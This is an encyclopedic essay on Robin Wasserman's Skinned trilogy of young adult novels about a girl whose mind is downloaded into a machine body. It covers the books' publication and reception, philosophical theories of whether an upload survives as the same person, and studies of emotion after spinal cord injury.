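# Robin Wasserman's Skinned trilogy: a girl's mind downloaded into a machine body

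## The three novels, their author and the world they describe

The Skinned trilogy consists of three young adult science fiction novels by the American writer Robin Wasserman: *Skinned* (2008), *Crashed* (2009) and *Wired* (2010). The narrator, Lia Kahn, is seventeen when a car crash destroys her body. A corporation called BioMax scans her brain and runs the result on a computer inside an artificial body. The characters call this procedure the download. The general term for running a copy of a person's mind on a computer is mind uploading. Lia wakes up thinking of herself as Lia, but many of the people around her, including her sister, think that Lia is dead and that a machine is using her name.

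People who have been downloaded call themselves mechs and call anyone with an organic body an org. The insult for a mech is "skinner", the source of the first book's title.

### Where the idea came from

Wasserman, who was born in Philadelphia in 1978, has a master's degree in the history of science and worked as an editor before she became a writer. Rebecca Onion, in *The Skinned Trilogy on the Market*, traces the idea for *Skinned* to a class Wasserman took on the history of mechanical life. Wasserman told the anthologist John Joseph Adams in Reactor's *Robin Wasserman, author of Skinned* (2008) that she had done most of her research on automata in graduate school. It covered the Enlightenment fashion for clockwork figures, industrial-age worries about mechanised workers, and the war machines and computers of the twentieth century. The notes to a later Reactor podcast interview mention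 one of the automata she studied, the Defecating Duck, an eighteenth-century machine that appeared to eat grain and excrete it.

Wasserman knew what she wanted to say about people and machines, but she had picked a near-future setting without considering how hard it would be to make it believable. She spent a long time reading futurists' predictions to build it, and called this the most demanding and most satisfying part of the work. She also read the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio on emotion and the sense of self, and accounts of spinal cord injury, which shaped the way Lia experiences her new body.

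Wasserman called *Skinned* her "first real science fiction novel". She had already written the Seven Deadly Sins series, *Hacking Harvard*, and the Chasing Yesterday books of 2007, although some descriptions call *Skinned* her debut. In Chasing Yesterday, a girl wakes up in a ruin without her memory. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wasserman, Robin* treats her as a forerunner of Lia, since both have to recover a lost identity.

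### Publication and the new titles

Simon Pulse, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, published one volume each September from 2008 to 2010. In 2011 it reissued them as *Frozen*, *Shattered* and *Torn*, under the series name Cold Awakening. The text is the same; the publisher advertised new titles, covers and format, but no revision. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates *Frozen* to 2009 in the body of its article and to 2011 in its bibliography. The later date is right, as the bookseller Schweitzer lists the reissue's publication date as 25 October 2011.

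The books were already a trilogy before the relaunch, although Machine Vision's database entry *Skinned* might suggest that the relaunch turned a single novel into one. Wasserman was already working on the second of the three books in December 2008, and the last came out a year before the retitling.

The publisher's copy for the reissue is also unreliable in places. Bookshare's *Frozen* page promotes the first book with a Kirkus Reviews line about "a convincing and imaginative dystopia", but Kirkus wrote that about *Wired*. The plot summary that follows is also for *Wired*. It sets the opening two months after the end of *Crashed*, but in the opening chapter, which Barnes & Noble's *Torn* page reprints, Lia has been BioMax's public face for six months.

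### Lia's world

Wasserman set the story in the twenty-first century, in a future she wanted to feel like an outgrowth of the present. Claire Rosser, reviewing *Skinned* for the magazine KLIATT, guessed that it takes place about a hundred years ahead, which is slightly too far. The world has deteriorated by the time of the story, and Jill Murphy, in *Skinned by Robin Wasserman*, lists climate change and nuclear war among the causes. Whole cities lie under the sea, and Lia says in *Wired* that the water is so toxic that only algae and jellyfish live in it.

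The rich live in country mansions and the poor in the cities, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes is unusual for a dystopia. Murphy describes most people as either wage slaves in company-run "corp towns" or scraping by in the ruined cities, where life is worse. Companies have also taken over much of what states used to do. Legislative committees still exist in *Wired*, where Lia has to perform for them, but a corporate security force pardons a man for his part in an attack on mechs.

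People of Lia's class live very comfortably. Parents buy their children's genes before birth. Cars drive themselves, refrigerators monitor what their owners' bodies need, toilets analyse waste, and a quick operation called a lift-tuck makes a face look younger. Lia's friends take b-mods, drugs that adjust mood, to get through lunch. Nobody owns a personal computer any more. People use screens called ViMs, or Virtual Machines, to reach a network whose data all sit on a few enormous servers, which figure in the trilogy's ending. Each person keeps a "zone" on the network, a personal site that stores their images, messages and everything else from birth to death. Wasserman told Reactor that this online life is in many ways more real to them than their offline one.

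### The story

At the start of *Skinned*, Lia is a track star at the top of her school's social order and her father's favourite, and she is convinced that poor people would be better off if they tried harder. After the crash her parents choose the download. BioMax has no time to build a body that resembles her, so, as Rosser explains, Lia gets an approximate fit and sees a stranger in the mirror. On her way home from the operation she is met by protesters from the Faithers, a religious movement that denies that mechs are human. She tries and fails to go back to her old life. Her coach drops her from the cross-country team. Her boyfriend, Walker, will touch her only when he is drunk, and her younger sister, Zo, takes over both Walker and Lia's circle of friends. Only one classmate stands by her, Auden Heller, an outsider whose mother refused to pay for genetic enhancements. Another mech,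 the very rich Quinn, introduces her to a group led by Jude, who has no patience with mechs who pretend to be orgs. Lia keeps pretending until Auden goes over a waterfall in an unnecessary attempt to save her and is left with artificial limbs and damaged organs.

In *Crashed*, about six months after the accident, Lia has left her family and lives on Quinn's estate with Quinn, Jude, Jude's quiet deputy Riley, and Ani, a mech in love with Quinn. Jude and Riley come from the city and, as Onion points out, volunteered for the download because they were poor, whereas Lia's family chose it because she would otherwise have died. Lia and Riley become a couple. Rai Savona has given up leading the Faithers to found the Brotherhood of Man, which opposes mechs and kidnaps them, and Auden is his right-hand man. Jude sets out to blow up a laboratory full of orgs, and Lia first helps him and then stops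 him. Jude becomes a fugitive, Auden takes over the Brotherhood, and Riley burns in the explosion, though BioMax restores him from a stored copy of his memories.

At the start of *Wired*, Lia is back with her parents. Her father, whom Kirkus Reviews (2010) identifies as a BioMax executive, gives her the money she needs to help Riley in exchange for public appearances for the company. To convince orgs that mechs are harmless, she spends fifteen days in a "vidlife", a round-the-clock broadcast in which the audience decides what she does and a voice in her head passes on the orders. Then Jude comes back with information about BioMax, and Lia and Zo, enemies for the first two books, break into the company together and run away from home. They find a plan that threatens every mech. Riley is lost for good this time, along with his stored copy. At the end, Lia gives up her body and merges with the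 network.

### What caused the crash

At the start of *Wired*, Lia says she got into a car, pulled onto the highway and hit a shipping truck. The accident is odd because cars in her world drive themselves, and *Wired* eventually explains it. According to the publisher's copy, "a shocking truth about the accident" pushes Lia into a decision she cannot take back.

Reviewers have mostly kept the secret, but readers who finished the series have revealed parts of it. One customer, in a review reposted by the online shop Desertcart, recalls that Lia was covering a job for Zo that night, at Zo's request, and had started the car with Zo's card. Another writes that in *Wired* Lia quarrels with her father, learns shocking things about her own death and then leaves home with Zo. On Goodreads, one reader calls the revelation about the father intense and very sad, and another writes that the man Lia trusted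 most had betrayed her.

A fairly obvious reading of these pieces is that the crash was no accident, that Lia's father had a part in it, and that Zo was the daughter who should have been in the car. Readers mention only the father's betrayal more or less directly. The rest is inference, though it would explain why the sisters leave together and why one reader describes Zo, too, as a victim of betrayal.

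### Reception

The trade reviews were mostly good. Kirkus Reviews (2008) praised the "blunt dialogue and realistic characters" of *Skinned* and found its well-drawn world "highly reminiscent" of M. T. Anderson's *Feed* (2002), a novel about American teenagers with the internet wired into their brains. Both novels show rich, bored adolescents spending half their lives on a network while the planet decays, but Lia, unlike Anderson's teenagers, no longer has a brain. Kirkus Reviews (2009) called *Crashed* a "thought-provoking bioethical conundrum". The 2010 review of *Wired* was also warm, but it described the crash as having left Lia "all but brain dead". That cannot be right, because the download needs a brain intact enough to scan, and the magazine's own review of *Skinned* says the crash spared her mind.

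Mary E. Pearson's *The Adoration of Jenna Fox*, also from 2008, resembles the trilogy more closely. In *Crashed*, Cassady (2010) recommends Wasserman's second volume to fans of Pearson's novel. Pearson's heroine also wakes after a car accident in a largely artificial body, which her father, a biotech scientist, rebuilt with a gel he invented. Unlike Lia, she keeps a small part of her original brain. She has also lost her memory and has to discover what her parents did, whereas Lia and everyone else know within days what Lia is.

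Ed Goldberg, who reviewed for the librarians' magazine VOYA, found *Skinned* interesting and fast-paced. He had little praise for the finale, *Wired*, which he criticized for an unrealistic plot, too much recapitulation and a confusing victory. In School Library Journal, Kristin Anderson noted continuity errors in *Wired*, such as mechs recharging in a zone without wireless power, but still found it a satisfying conclusion.

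People disagree about Lia. Greta Holt, in Children's Literature, warned that some readers would lose patience with her. Sanderson (2010), in *Skinned*, thought the story more convincing because Lia is sometimes hard to like. Wasserman seems to have intended her to be hard to like, at least at first, since she told Reactor that Lia is "not particularly likeable at the outset".

The trilogy never became a craze. This puzzled Onion in 2010, shortly after *Wired* appeared, because the mechs had what the vampires in Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight* had: they were cold, beautiful, powerful and formerly human, and the heroine had two of them to choose between. Yet there were no "Team Jude" T-shirts and no sign of a film. Her best explanation is the books' mood. Meyer's Edward gets over his sorrow about his lost soul fairly quickly, while Lia's grief for her body never lifts, even when she is kissing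 Riley, and some online reviewers found the books almost oppressively sad. Onion offers no sales figures, so this is a critic's guess, though a plausible one, about how readers responded.

The ratings show how many readers dropped away. In June 2026 Goodreads' *Robin Wasserman* page had these figures:

| Volume | Average, out of 5 | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| *Skinned* | 3.54 | 12,892 |
| *Crashed* | 3.72 | 4,512 |
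| *Wired* | 3.65 | 3,240 |

About a quarter as many people rated the last book, *Wired*, as rated the first. This probably explains part of the sequels' higher average ratings, since readers who disliked *Skinned* had little reason to continue. Many reviewers of *Wired* were angry about the ending, which they found abrupt or could not follow, and one threw the book at a wall. Even so, more than half of those who rated the book gave it four or five stars. Readers who disliked the ending may have been more likely to write about it.

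Sources also disagree somewhat about what the books are about. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares Lia in her new body to the operator of a giant robot, then says that her focus "turns to relationships with her male peers". When Wasserman was asked in 2008 how the story was personal to her, she said it was "much more about what's going on inside Lia's head", about a girl who no longer understands who she is. She was speaking of the first volume, before the sequels were out, and the romance with Riley and the pull towards Jude do take up much of the later books. But the Encyclopedia's remark leaves out Zo and the father. Kirkus Reviews thought *Wired* was above all about Lia's family, and even the love scenes tend to return to her own condition. When a stranger kisses her on the vidlife, she counts the seconds and notices that he has no taste or smell.

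## How the download works and whether Lia survives it

The download destroys the patient's brain. As Wasserman described it to Reactor in December 2008, technicians freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them and map the result onto a computer. The computer goes into a mechanical body that looks human from the outside but has no blood or organs. The resulting mech regularly backs up its memories so that BioMax can load the mind into another body if necessary. In *Wired*, every mech does this daily with an uplinker, a device that sends the copy to a secure server.

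The novels describe the machinery only in passing. In *Crashed* Lia calls the computer a "quantum cerebral matrix", and she isn't sure how much of herself BioMax managed to get into it. In *Wired* she speaks of uploading "spongy brain matter" into hardware, which is slightly wrong because only a description of the tissue goes into the machine.

### Where the procedure comes from

Wasserman told Reactor that scientists speculate about the best way to do this and that she had "cobbled together the procedure from their research", but she didn't name them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) describe the same method in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They use "emulation" to mean a software model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would have. They propose scanning the preserved tissue, interpreting the images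 to build the model, and running the model on a computer along with a body and surroundings for it. The report came out in the same year as *Skinned*, so Wasserman more likely met the idea in earlier writing. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), for instance, had already suggested freezing a brain shortly before death and scanning it one thin layer at a time.

By 2026 laboratories had sliced and scanned very small brains and small pieces of larger ones. The FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons imaged in roughly 7,000 slices, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). The MICrONS Consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). A human brain has over a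 million times that volume. A wiring diagram of dead tissue also leaves out much of how the living cells behaved, such as how each one responds to its inputs and how its connections change with learning. The MICrONS team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the living mouse, partly to connect wiring with behaviour. BioMax has no such recordings of Lia, and nobody knows how to do the step described as "mapped onto a computer" for a human being.

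### Is the narrator Lia Kahn?

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of machine intelligence and mind uploading, asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Wasserman settles the first question by making a mech the narrator. She leaves the second open, and *Skinned* begins with it. In the sample of the German edition from the publisher Loewe Verlag, the narrator's reasoning on the first page comes to this:

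1. Lia Kahn is dead.
2. The narrator is Lia Kahn.
3. So the narrator is dead.

She thinks even a rather dim child could work this out. Her only difficulty is that she isn't dead.

At this point she believes she is lying paralysed in a hospital bed, in her own body, but there are hints that she is wrong. She can hear her father breathing but can't hear herself breathe. The doctors read out brain-wave frequencies, and she feels heat, cold, terror and hilarity for no apparent reason, presumably because someone is testing the new hardware. In a moment of hysteria she thinks of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am." The argument shows that somebody is thinking, but not that the thinker is Lia, because a copy with all her memories would think the same thing just as confidently.

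The third line follows from the first two, so anyone who agrees that the narrator is alive has to reject line 1 or line 2. Which one they reject depends on their theory of personal identity, an account of what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another. None of the philosophers who developed the main theories wrote about Wasserman's novels, so their verdicts on Lia are inferences.

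Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal's life processes do. Lia's animal is certainly dead. In *Crashed* she says that after the accident the doctors flayed her old body and then burned it as medical waste. On Olson's view, line 1 is true and line 2 is false, and the narrator is a new being who woke up in BioMax's machine with another girl's memories. The view has considerable strengths, since it explains how each of us could once have been a foetus with no memories or character, and how a patient in a permanent coma can still be somebody's mother.

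The usual objection to Olson's view is based on brain transplants. If surgeons moved Lia's brain into another body, most people would say that Lia had moved too and left a brainless animal behind. But this does little to show that the mech is Lia, because a transplant keeps the brain intact and BioMax cut Lia's into slices. Someone could reject Olson's view, hold that a person goes wherever the brain goes, and still conclude that Lia died.

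Anyone who says Lia survived has to hold that a person continues wherever memory and character continue. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the most careful version of this idea. A later person is psychologically connected to an earlier one through direct links, such as remembering what the earlier one did, carrying out her intentions, or keeping her beliefs and temperament. The two are psychologically continuous when overlapping chains of strong connections join them, so an old woman can be the same person as a child whose days she has mostly forgotten. The mech remembers Lia's races, her boyfriend and her quarrels with her sister. If that is enough for her to have survived, line 1 is false.

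A doctor in *Skinned* takes this position. In a passage readers posted on Goodreads' *Skinned Quotes*, the doctor tells Lia that "the body of Lia Kahn is dead" and that she should be grateful she didn't die with it. This resolves the puzzle by finding an ambiguity in line 1, since Lia survived the death of her body. Kirkus Reviews assumed much the same in 2008 when it wrote of Lia "reentering her familiar life".

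The doctor concludes this too quickly, though, because it matters how the memories got into the new head. Parfit distinguishes versions of the theory by the cause they require. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, so on that version Lia is dead, as she is on Olson's view. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all. Parfit sees no good reason to insist on the normal one. He compares the case to artificial eyes. If they gave a blind person visual experiences that reliably matched the scene in front of her, it would hardly matter that those experiences were caused in an unusual way.

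I find it hard to say that he is wrong about eyes, but copying has a problem that eyes don't have.

A mind can be downloaded more than once, and Chalmers builds an argument on this. If BioMax could scan a brain without cutting it, Lia could recover in one room while the mech woke up in the next. Nearly everyone would say that the girl in the bed was Lia and the mech was a copy. In the books, the scan kills the girl, but the mech comes into being in exactly the same way, so it is hard to see how the girl's death could turn it from a copy into Lia.

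One reply is that a person at a later time is whoever best continues the earlier one. The mech is then Lia if the girl is dead, but not if she is alive, because the living girl would continue Lia better. This gives the answer the doctor wants, but it makes Lia's survival as the mech depend on whether the girl is dead, which has no effect on the mech itself.

Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's brain with working electronic parts, one hundredth at a time, while he kept talking. It seems implausible that any single step would kill him, and if none does, he survives the whole series. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading preserves the person. He is less sure about uploading that destroys the brain first and builds the copy afterwards, which is the only kind BioMax offers.

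Parfit thinks that people who argue about lines 1 and 2 are worrying about the wrong thing. He imagines surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be Parfit, since they are two people. Yet each has everything he would want from his own future, and it would be odd to treat a double success as equivalent to death. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, not identity, and that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival.

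On Parfit's view, once we know that Lia's organism died and that a mech woke with her memories, there is no further fact about whether the mech is really Lia, so we can accept or reject either line of the puzzle. He rejects Lia's unstated assumption that something terrible follows if the mech isn't her. But his view isn't entirely comforting, because psychological connections come in degrees. The further the mech's feelings and character drifted from Lia's, the less it would keep of what mattered.

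The publisher's summary of *Wired* suggests another solution, in which Lia dies and wakes up a few days later, so line 1 was true for a while and is now false. People do say that a watch stops existing when a watchmaker takes it apart and exists again when he puts it back together, but he uses the same parts, and BioMax kept none of Lia's.

The choice of theory makes little practical difference to Lia, because she was going to die anyway. She gains a life if the download preserves her and loses almost nothing if it doesn't. The choice matters a great deal to Jude and Riley, who volunteered out of poverty. If Olson is right, BioMax killed two boys and gave their memories to machines. In *Wired*, Lia sneers at the "skinnerheads", orgs who wear metallic decals and claim to long for life as a mech, for not wanting it enough to have their brains cut open. Their reluctance is sensible on at least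 two of the theories above.

### What Riley loses

Riley goes through a second kind of copying when he burns in the explosion in *Crashed*. His brain is long gone by then, so BioMax works from his last backup. Lia describes the result in *Wired* as a different body with the same mind, and Onion adds that by this volume he has a model closer to his original appearance (he was black). The sequence looks like this:

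| Stage | What happens | What the restored Riley remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | The uplinker sends a copy of his memories to the server | Everything up to this point |
| Hours lived | He goes on with his day and betrays Jude | Nothing |
| Destruction | The explosion burns his body and the computer in it | Nothing |
| Restoration | BioMax runs the stored copy in another body | His new life from here on |

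With daily backups, the memory gap can be as long as a day, and would average half a day if accidents happened at random. Riley loses more than the memory of how he died, which is all Lia says is missing. A few pages later we learn that he also doesn't know he betrayed Jude, or that he saw his best friend look at him with hatred. Lia has filled the gap with a story in which neither thing happened, and he can't check it.

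Lia's download had no such memory gap because BioMax scanned her actual brain after the crash. A backup made that morning would have left the crash out. In the Loewe Verlag sample, she tells people that she hit her head and blacked out, but she remembers lying trapped in the wreck, seeing smoke and bone, and starting to burn.

Parfit discusses a case very close to Riley's. He had taken sleeping pills that erase the memory of the time just before sleep. During that time, he observes, he was continuous with his past self but not with the man who would wake up, and he was on a short psychological branch that was about to end. He didn't think of this as dying. If he is right, Riley has survived and has lost the memory of some hours, as people do after a concussion.

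The comparison is good but imperfect, because the man who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain, and the forgotten half-hour may have left some trace in it, while nothing from Riley's last hours reaches the new body. The restored Riley hasn't yet chosen to turn on Jude, and he has lost whatever led to that choice and whatever it did to him. If the Riley in the fire had time to think about it, he could expect someone to wake up with his name and his past, but without any memory of being him at that moment.

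In *Crashed*, Lia wonders what it would be like if her plane exploded. BioMax would load her stored memories into a new body, and "that 'me'" would remember nothing after the last backup. The quotation marks around "me" are hers. She decides it is for the best, since dying once was enough, so at this stage she counts the car crash as a death.

### Whether mechs can die

A downloaded person can die in the trilogy. In *Wired*, Riley is destroyed along with his stored copy, and this time he doesn't come back. The publisher's description of *Frozen* promises that Lia "can't ever truly die", Kirkus Reviews wrote in 2010 of "a mech that cannot die", and Lia says at the start of *Crashed* that machines can't die.

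According to a more careful blurb for the ebook of *Skinned*, Lia need never die as long as she keeps backing up her memories. But a mech who uses the uplinker conscientiously still depends on the server surviving, a new body being available and somebody at BioMax being willing to run the copy. If some version of the psychological theory is correct, a mech can survive the destruction of her body. On a stricter view, the first explosion killed one Riley and the second loss killed another.

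The backups also make it possible, in principle, to run two copies of the same mech. In the restorations described at the start of the two sequels, only one copy runs at a time. Riley burns before BioMax starts his replacement, and Lia imagines the same order of events for herself. But Riley's backup was already on the server in the hours before he burned, and nothing about the technology would have prevented BioMax from waking it early. Two Rileys would then have had an equal claim to the same childhood, and Lia could hardly have said that he was simply "back".

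After Wasserman left the podcast, its hosts took up this problem. According to the notes to Reactor's *GGG#019* (2010), they went from mind uploading to *Star Trek*'s transporters and then to James Patrick Kelly's story "Think Like a Dinosaur" (1995). In the story, travellers cross space by being copied, and the original must be destroyed. When a transmission appears to fail, the operator lets the traveller out, then learns that her copy has arrived safely and that he has to kill the original. Kelly shows the death that a destructive scan normally hides, whereas Wasserman's order of events keeps it hidden, which makes it easier to accept the restored Riley as Riley.

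### "Perfect copies"

As BioMax's spokeswoman in *Wired*, Lia repeatedly tells audiences that mechs are the same people they used to be, "perfect copies of our old selves", and exactly like the orgs listening to her. She says privately that she is lying, but not which part is the lie. The third claim is plainly false, since Lia has a power converter instead of a heart. The first two are also hard to reconcile, because even a perfect copy of a painting is a different object from the original.

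Parfit begins his discussion of identity by distinguishing being exactly alike from being the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is still the same ball, though it has changed. So the downloaded Lia could be a perfect copy of the original without being her, or she could be the original Lia, greatly changed.

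When Lia talks about herself, she mostly describes change. In *Crashed* she tells Jude that the spoiled girl she used to be is gone, and calls herself version 2.0. Wasserman told Reactor in 2008 that Lia slowly comes to understand that she is "not the old Lia Kahn" and is "something new", and that in the second book she tries to lock her humanity away and become a machine. People say such things after a divorce or a religious conversion without meaning that anyone has died. On this reading, the word "perfect" is the lie, but Lia may still have survived.

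Lia sometimes talks as if she were a copy of the daughter her father lost, rather than the same daughter, changed. She says that he got his daughter back, "or at least a reasonable simulacrum thereof". Yet on the same pages she wishes she could be the living, breathing Lia Kahn who got into the car, and talks about that girl's past as her own. She never settles on one account. She can't use her memories to decide, because they would be the same whether she was Lia or a copy.

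## What a body without ordinary sensation does to Lia's mind

Lia's memories survive the download, but she loses most of the ways she used to sense the world. Her skin is synflesh, a synthetic material that looks and feels nearly real but is hard to break and doesn't show a mark when slapped. She has porcelain teeth, pinpricks of golden light in her pupils and a wireless power converter where her heart would be. She doesn't breathe, eat or need to sleep, as Kirkus Reviews noted in 2008. She can't sweat, shiver or cry. Mechs can add abilities that orgs lack, such as infrared vision, internal GPS and an implant for talking silently to one another, but Lia gives these up when she moves back in with her parents.

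Lia can see, hear, touch things and detect temperature, but she can't taste or smell. In the chapter of *Wired* that Barnes & Noble reprints, she says that her mind processes music as "little more than syncopated noise". Early in *Skinned*, in the sample from Loewe Verlag, she imagines how she would have spent her last day if she had known it was coming. She would have eaten a lot of chocolate and runny cheese, listened to music she no longer cares about, and felt a cool pillow grow warm against her cheek.

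### Registering cold and feeling it

Wasserman told Reactor that when Lia puts her hand on ice, she registers the temperature and knows that it is cold, but she doesn't feel the cold.

Wasserman also said that Lia's brain processes these signals as sensations, although none exactly matches what she felt in her old body. In *Wired*, Lia describes her nerves as fakes that "let me feel but made nothing feel real". So she probably does have sensations, rather than just detecting temperature as a thermometer does, but they seem false to her. People with depersonalisation, a psychiatric condition, describe something similar. They can tell that they are being touched, but the touch seems remote or unreal.

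Wasserman made an exception for extreme sensations, including extreme pain, which overwhelm Lia's awareness that they are artificial. The claim in the publisher's description of *Frozen* that Lia "will never feel pain again" is therefore wrong. The ebook blurb for *Skinned* has the weaker claim that she "need never" feel it, but even that is hard to reconcile with the first chapter, in which pain explodes in the darkness and is all she is while it lasts.

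Oddly, when Lia's head strikes a tiled floor again and again in that chapter, she hears the noise but feels nothing. Presumably the technicians can trigger pain directly in the computer before they have properly connected it to the body.

### Waking up

When Lia first wakes, she can't tell whether she is lying down or standing. With her eyes shut, she can't even tell whether she has legs. Her father's voice sounds muffled and tinny but also too clear. She wants to giggle but can't find her mouth. Then she panics, and in her mind she hears her heart hammering, feels her lungs tighten and tastes the salt of tears.

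After the first burst of pain, unprompted sensations and moods come over Lia in waves. A feeling of well-being turns into warmth and then into a fire she can barely stand. She never sleeps. Between waves she bargains, though she has nobody to bargain with. At first she asks to get out of bed, later only to open her eyes and speak, and finally to die.

Lia's first movements are involuntary. Her eyes open. An arm flies up and drops back onto the bed, and she is overjoyed to see that it is whole, though she can't feel it. She knows that her legs are moving only because she hears them drumming on the mattress. Her neck arches, and she falls to the floor, unable to close her eyes. Somebody with soft, plump hands finally holds her head still.

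Wasserman read about spinal cord injuries to get the details of Lia's rehabilitation right, and found that the injuries had more in common with the story than she had expected.

### Looking for something to feel

If only extreme sensations seem real, a mech who wants to feel something has a good reason to do dangerous things, as the mechs in *Crashed* do. Kirkus Reviews described the group on Quinn's estate as "all searching for something to make them feel", and Onion compared their thrill-seeking to the vampires' flights through the trees in *Twilight*.

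Lia's memories make things worse for her because she can compare each new sensation with them. She remembers chocolate and her cat's silky fur. She enjoys kissing Riley, but Onion observes that she can never quite stop comparing it with kissing Walker, her org boyfriend. In *Skinned* she recalls the stubble on Walker's chin and the taste of peppermint on his lips, from which she knew that he had chewed gum that morning instead of brushing his teeth. Even if Riley had stubble, Lia could not taste peppermint on his lips.

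In *Wired*, Lia has to perform desire in public. During the vidlife she spends three days dancing at a club, the Wilding, where the voice in her head picks out a man covered in metallic decals and orders her to tell him she wants him, which she does. While he kisses her, she tells herself that viewers will see that mechs and orgs have desire in common. After a minute she shoves him so hard that he falls into the crowd.

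Lia feels a good deal in the scene, including the man's wet tongue where it doesn't belong, so her body isn't numb. She feels no pleasure, but she loves Riley and didn't choose this man, so an org in her position might not have enjoyed it either. She has the same artificial nerves twelve days later, on the same show, when Jude kisses her at a party and she notices how soft his lips are and that his silent chest against hers is "a perfect fit".

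### The idea behind the book

Wasserman told Reactor that much of the book came from the insight that a lot of what seems to happen in our heads really happens in our bodies. Fear clenches the muscles, and nervousness flutters in the stomach. Lia has no stomach, so Wasserman wondered how Lia's mind would make up for the loss.

One of her two sources was Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) and *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), he explains an emotional feeling roughly as follows:

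1. The brain detects something that matters, such as a car heading straight for you.
2. It changes the state of the body through nerves and hormones, so that the heart speeds up and the muscles tense.
3. Brain regions that monitor the body register these changes.
4. You feel afraid because your brain represents the changed body together with the car.

William James and Carl Lange proposed versions of this idea in the 1880s, long before Damasio. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) says a major weakness of such theories is that they don't explain why some events make us run away and others don't. Damasio's first step at least allows for an explanation, since the brain has to judge the car dangerous before the heart can race.

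Damasio also allows for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain produces the pattern that a racing heart would cause without making the heart race. He bases the sense of self on the brain's continuous map of the body. Lia keeps her memories after the download but loses the butterflies in her stomach. If Damasio is right, her sense of self also changes, because it now depends on a map of a machine.

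On this account, Lia can still recognise danger, but she has no heart or gut for the second step to act on, and little for the third to register. Her feelings should be weak unless the shortcut still works. In the first chapter of *Skinned* it seems to work very well. She hears a heartbeat, though she no longer has a heart, and feels terror when nothing has frightened her and her body is barely connected. Damasio noted that patients with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes, often seem calmer than expected, and he thought their lack of bodily response might be why. Lia is in much the same position but panics at once. The scene fits the shortcut better than it fits the idea Wasserman says she built the book on.

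### Emotion after spinal cord injury

Wasserman's other source was the experience of people with paralysis, some of whom felt that losing bodily sensations had distanced them from the world and their own emotions. Spinal cord injuries also offer a test of the theory. *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries* (2021) explains that these injuries interrupt signals from the limbs and some of those from the internal organs. Higher injuries disrupt signals from more of the body. If feelings depend on these signals, people with high injuries should feel less emotion.

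Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, found that they did. Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 male veterans with spinal cord injuries, five at each of five levels from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked them to compare their emotions before and after the injury, which had happened a median of 11 years earlier.

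| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Overall | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Men with high spinal injuries generally lost the most sexual excitement, anger and fear. One man with a neck injury said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another said he yelled and cursed at injustice because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but his anger had lost its heat. He had also slept with a stranger and felt nothing, and said sex meant something to him only if he cared about the woman. His account resembles Lia's experience at the Wilding.

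But Hohmann had no comparison group, relied on old memories, and expected to find a loss before he began. In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991) also point to a flaw in his instructions. He asked for a particularly notable emotional experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from afterwards, which may have biased the answers towards a decline.

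They studied 37 Dutch patients and scored each remembered experience separately, using questionnaires that distinguished bodily responses, such as shaking hands, from mental ones, such as a sense of having no control. Twenty-three patients could recall similar frights from before and after their injury. Their average score for mental fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while bodily fear stayed at 7.6. Among the 32 patients compared for anger, neither score changed significantly. All the patients also rated directly how five emotions had changed, and the averages on 18 of 20 scales pointed towards stronger emotion. The results were much the same for the 14 with neck injuries. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily signs of fear, but their mental fear was no weaker.

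This study also depended on memory and had no uninjured comparison group. Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher (1988) compared people with spinal cord injuries to people with other disabilities and people with none. Those with spinal cord injuries still had intense emotions, and many felt some of them more strongly than before their injuries.

Hohmann had an explanation for negative results. Some of his patients had told an earlier, able-bodied interviewer that little had changed, and later admitted that they had lied to avoid seeming odd. The interviewers in the Dutch study were all able-bodied too. Bermond and colleagues reply that nobody seemed uncomfortable, but the earlier patients had hidden their reluctance, so this isn't very reassuring. But about a fifth of the Dutch patients changed their minds about their own emotions after hearing what the theories predicted. If people are that suggestible,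 an interviewer as committed as Hohmann could easily have influenced his patients.

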